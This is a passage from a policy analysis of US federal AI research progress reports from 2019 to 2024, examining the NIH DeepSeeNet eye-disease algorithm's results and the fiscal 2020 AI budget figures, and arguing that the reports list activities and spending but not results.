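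But this defense only covers what OSTP left out. OSTP chose to include the Homeland Security entry, and a highlight should be specific. The press release, in the copy at UC Davis, also lists understanding AI's "ethical and societal implications" among the areas where the report details activities and breakthroughs. Still, a vague entry is evidence more about OSTP's reporting than about the department, which may have done more against bias than it suggests.

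## What the list of agency work measures, and what followed it

The press accounts describe only a few entries outside security, explanation and fairness: AI Next, the work for first responders, the NIH eye-disease algorithm and the Department of Agriculture's advances in AI for farming, which MeriTalk mentions without giving details.

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), published two months earlier, describes similar work more fully. DARPA wanted AI Next to make AI more robust and to develop "next-generation AI". Homeland Security was funding research and trials of systems that sort information from many sources to show first responders what is happening in near real time. An Agriculture Department grant program was using AI, among other methods, to study what farming will need. These descriptions cover the aims of the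 work but not its results, such as whether first responders got better information or farmers got better harvests.

In its 2020 annual report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy argued, as the 2016 Plan had, that the government should fund what companies won't. It wrote that many hard problems remain "that industry is unlikely to solve", because some have no near-term market and others serve public needs that won't earn a profit. This claim is narrower than the claim that industry research is mostly near-term, and it is easier to defend, because the broader claim would need evidence about what companies work on, which a list of federal projects can't provide. Even the narrower claim fits some entries better than others. Fire departments are public bodies with small budgets, so companies may well neglect them, but a company could hope to sell a program that detects eye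 disease.

### The eye-disease algorithm

Edwards does not name the NIH algorithm. It is probably the one in *DeepSeeNet* (Peng, Dharssi and colleagues, 2018), a study from two NIH institutes. Another candidate is a system for detecting one late form of the same disease, described in a 2019 study by Keenan and colleagues. According to the review *Can artificial intelligence with multimodal imaging outperform traditional methods*, that system found 69% of cases and retinal specialists found 59%, though the margins of error overlap.

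Age-related macular degeneration damages the center of the retina and causes about 9% of the world's blindness. Doctors check each eye for large drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and for changes in pigment, then combine the findings from both eyes into a score from 0 to 4. The chance of developing late disease within five years is 0.4% for a patient who scores 0 and 47.3% for one who scores 4. Peng and colleagues gave a score of 5 to patients who already had late disease in either eye.

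DeepSeeNet works in the same order as a doctor. One neural network estimates the size of the drusen, another checks for pigment changes and a third checks for late disease. The program then applies the usual scoring rule to these findings. It is easier to check than the woodpecker system because it displays the findings behind the score, so a doctor who disagrees about the drusen can see how that changes the result. How each network reaches its finding is still hard to explain.

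The researchers used 59,302 photographs from 4,549 people in an NIH-sponsored clinical trial that began in 1992. They trained the networks on photographs from 4,099 of these people and tested them on photographs from the other 450. Trained graders at the University of Wisconsin had already scored the photographs, and the researchers used those grades as the correct answers. They compared the networks' results with the scores that 88 retinal specialists had recorded for the same 450 people at the start of the trial.

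| | DeepSeeNet | Retinal specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall score | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| Correct on drusen size | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Correct on pigment changes | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Correct on late disease | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Share of late disease found | 62.7% | 80.1% |

DeepSeeNet gave the correct overall score for roughly 302 patients, and the specialists did so for roughly 270. When DeepSeeNet was wrong about patients without late disease, it was usually off by one step.

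The two rows on late disease show that the result depends heavily on the measure used. Only 51 of the 900 test photographs showed late disease, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 94% of the time, and an accuracy of 96.7% is not impressive by comparison. DeepSeeNet missed about 19 of the 51 cases, while the specialists missed about 10. Peng and colleagues suggest that the networks had seen too few late cases, which made up 13% of the training photographs.

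The comparison also somewhat favors the program. DeepSeeNet was trained on tens of thousands of the Wisconsin center's grades, and the test measured agreement with that same center. The specialists had no such training. The result is still good, but "better than specialists" describes it too broadly.

### Whether it helped doctors

In *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, Chen, Keenan and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepSeeNet helps clinicians. They asked 24 clinicians to grade 240 patients from the program's test set with and without its help, a month apart. They scored the results using F1, which is high when a grader finds most of the true cases without adding many false ones. With the program's help, the average score rose from 37.7 to 45.5 out of 100, and 23 of the 24 clinicians improved. In the first round, the program also cut the average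 time per patient from about 40 seconds to 30. The saving was smaller in later rounds, as the clinicians got faster on their own.

For 19 of the 24 clinicians, the program alone did better on overall severity than the clinician and program together, so doctors were often overruling it when it was right. On late disease, by contrast, 18 clinicians did better with the program than it did alone, but the average gain from using it was too small to rule out chance.

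The program also did worse on patients from elsewhere. It scored 47.6 on its original test set but 39.0 on patients from a study in Singapore, though not all of the drop came from the change of population, because the two groups had different mixes of severity. After the researchers trained it further on photographs from a second American trial, its Singapore score rose to 52.4, while its score on the original patients barely changed. This suggests that the 2018 test could not show how well the program would work on other populations, because it used patients from the same trial as the training data. The weakness is common. In a review cited by Chen and colleagues, only 25 of 82 studies of AI for classifying disease included a test on outside data.

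If DeepSeeNet is the algorithm OSTP featured, the entry describes useful research, but it is weaker evidence of progress on the strategy it appeared under, funding long-term and risky AI research. Peng and colleagues took an existing image-recognition network, trained on ordinary photographs, and adapted it on a single graphics card. The long-term investment was the clinical trial, which NIH had begun 24 years before the 2016 Plan and whose photographs other researchers can request. The study is therefore better evidence of progress on Strategy 5, which covers shared datasets. Researchers did not learn how much the algorithm helped doctors until 2025, so OSTP could not have reported that in 2019.

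### Activities, money and results

A government could measure its AI research by activities, money or results. NIH building an eye-disease algorithm is an activity, and the $202.5 million requested for AI research at NIH in fiscal 2020 is money. A result would be how many more cases of late disease doctors catch. You can't infer much about one of these measures from another, because an agency can spend a lot on research that fails.

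The progress report mainly lists activities. In the budget supplement, the National Science and Technology Council assigned the agencies in the AI working group to maintain the report "to document Federal AI R&D programs". A list of programs serves that modest purpose well. NITRD and the trade press mention no baseline, target or budget figure in their summaries of the report. OSTP did use the word "baseline" in its 2020 annual report, but for the separate budget figures.

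Measuring results would have required a different kind of baseline. For the eye disease, an agency could have recorded in 2016 how often ordinary clinics missed late cases, set a better rate as a target, and measured again some years later. Even then, someone would have to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened without federal research. This is hard for one disease, let alone for 23 agencies, and it would be unfair to expect it of a 40-page report. But without some measurement of this kind, OSTP had little basis for its message about breakthroughs.

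OSTP seems to have recognized the difficulty. It wrote in 2020 that the quality and impact of AI investments were perhaps more important than the dollar total, although the total was what it had learned to count.

### The $973.5 million

The September 2019 budget supplement gave the first agency-by-agency account of federal AI research funding, which totaled $973.5 million for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020).

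| Agency | AI research request, fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $487.6 million |
| National Institutes of Health | $202.5 million |
| Department of Energy | $162.4 million |
| Food and Drug Administration | $38.5 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $30.5 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $23.8 million |
| All other reporting agencies | $28.2 million |
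| Defense Department, including DARPA | Not public |

This was the president's request to Congress, though OSTP later described it as reporting of "spending". The amounts Congress approved and the agencies then spent may differ from the request.

Agencies requested $654.4 million for work that is mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision, and another $319.1 million for AI work inside projects that are mainly about something else, such as robots or cybersecurity. The second amount depends heavily on judgment. NSF counted all $43.8 million of its request for intelligent robotics and autonomous systems as AI. NASA requested $53.5 million in the same category and NIH $241.9 million, and neither counted any of it. NASA's and NIH's robots may involve less AI, but if both agencies had followed NSF's practice, the government's total would have been about $1.27 billion, or 30% higher.

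The National Science and Technology Council warned that the new total could not be compared with earlier reports of AI funding because both the definition and the method had changed. The supplement does allow a comparison from 2018 to 2020 for the core AI category. Agencies spent $560.3 million on it in 2018 and expected to spend $644.2 million in 2019, so the $654.4 million request for 2020 was an increase of less than 2%. The Energy Department's share was to rise by about half and NIH's to fall by 14%. The administration wanted to cut the wider computing research budget by 3.5%, so the priority it gave AI mostly meant sparing it from the cuts.

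Defense is missing because the Defense Department and DARPA did not make their AI figures public. Kratsios said in a speech on 10 September 2019 that the department was investing nearly $1 billion in AI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019). This can't simply be added to the $973.5 million, because Kratsios included the Joint AI Center, whose job was to get AI into military use, while the supplement counts research. Still, the missing figures may account for around half of the government's AI effort.

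The progress report features DARPA prominently, including AI Next and the explainable AI program, but the budget total leaves out DARPA's AI funding. So a reader can't use the two documents together to work out what the listed activities cost.

The new figures made a funding target possible. In February 2020, OSTP reported that the president's next budget was on a path to double nondefense AI research funding by fiscal 2022. It included more than $850 million for NSF, an increase of over 70%. Doubling the funding is a clear goal that anyone could check later, which the research plan did not offer. But it is a goal for spending, so an agency could meet it without solving any of the problems in the plan.

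### The 2024 successor

The Biden administration updated the research plan in 2023. It kept the eight headings, with small changes of wording, and added a ninth on international cooperation in AI research. In July 2024, the National Science and Technology Council published a second progress report, the *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). The report describes a "noteworthy continuity" in federal strategy across administrations, and the similarity of the headings supports that description.

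The new report lists agencies alphabetically under each of the nine strategies and drops the 2019 report's arrangement by economic sector. Boxes describe work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report focuses mostly on agency work done since the 2023 plan, though its title gives the period as 2020 to 2024. As in the 2019 report, the headings for the whole period come from a plan published late in it.

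The 2019 report summarized the investments of 23 federal bodies across its eight strategies, according to Edwards. The 2024 report gives its overview in a table of 21 agencies and nine strategies, with an X wherever an agency makes "some level of effort". Long-term research has 18 Xs. Safety and security has 11, tied with standards and benchmarks for the fewest. The table is useful for finding out which agencies work on each strategy and which don't. But an agency gets the same X for a single pilot project as for a large research program, so the number of Xs doesn't measure how much work agencies are doing or whether it succeeds.

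A chart shows AI research funding from fiscal 2018 to 2024, and the accompanying text calls the increase "unprecedented growth". A series over several years is better than one year's request, and it puts money and activities in the same document. But the chart includes only core AI funding for 2018, because agencies had not yet reported the AI work inside other projects. In the 2020 request, adding that second category raised the total by 49%. Some of the difference between the 2018 bar and a later total therefore comes from the change in counting, not from growth. The chart also covers only unclassified investments.

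The chapter on safety and security is four pages long, while the one on long-term research is eight. Safety-related work also appears under long-term research, where the National Science and Technology Council reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration is developing a mathematical basis for verification and validation, so that scientists can trust AI results about nuclear weapons. Verification and validation is one of the aims of Strategy 4 that press accounts of the 2019 report did not mention. Homeland Security was studying attacks on AI systems and model drift, in which a model performs worse as real conditions diverge from its training data. Because agencies could place such work under either heading, the size of the safety chapter is a poor guide to how much safety research they were doing.

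Some entries do report results. AI that DARPA developed for simulated dogfights later flew a real F-16 over several days of tests. National Weather Service forecasters rated a lightning prediction tool highly and now use it widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried out an extra review of AI research proposals and published a study showing that the review caught some proposals with too few protections against risk. These entries are better than statements that something is a priority. Others, such as the claim that institutes funded by the Agriculture Department "have advanced knowledge" on themes from cybersecurity to farming, are as vague as anything in the accounts of the 2019 report.

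The 2024 report records how funding has changed, which the summaries of the first report do not. Neither that record nor the table of Xs measures results. The agencies picked the results that the report does include, and each is measured in its own way, so they can't be added up to show progress on a strategy. For the same reason, comparing the two reports can't show whether the government got better at AI security between 2019 and 2024. That would require results from the same test in both years, such as the accuracy of the best defense under a fixed attack, rather than a second set of examples.

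In April 2025 the second Trump administration published a Federal Register notice (90 FR 17835) asking the public how it should rewrite the 2023 plan. It wanted the new plan to focus on research that the federal government is especially well placed to do over the next three to five years. A narrower plan could make progress easier to judge, provided it records where each problem stands at the start.
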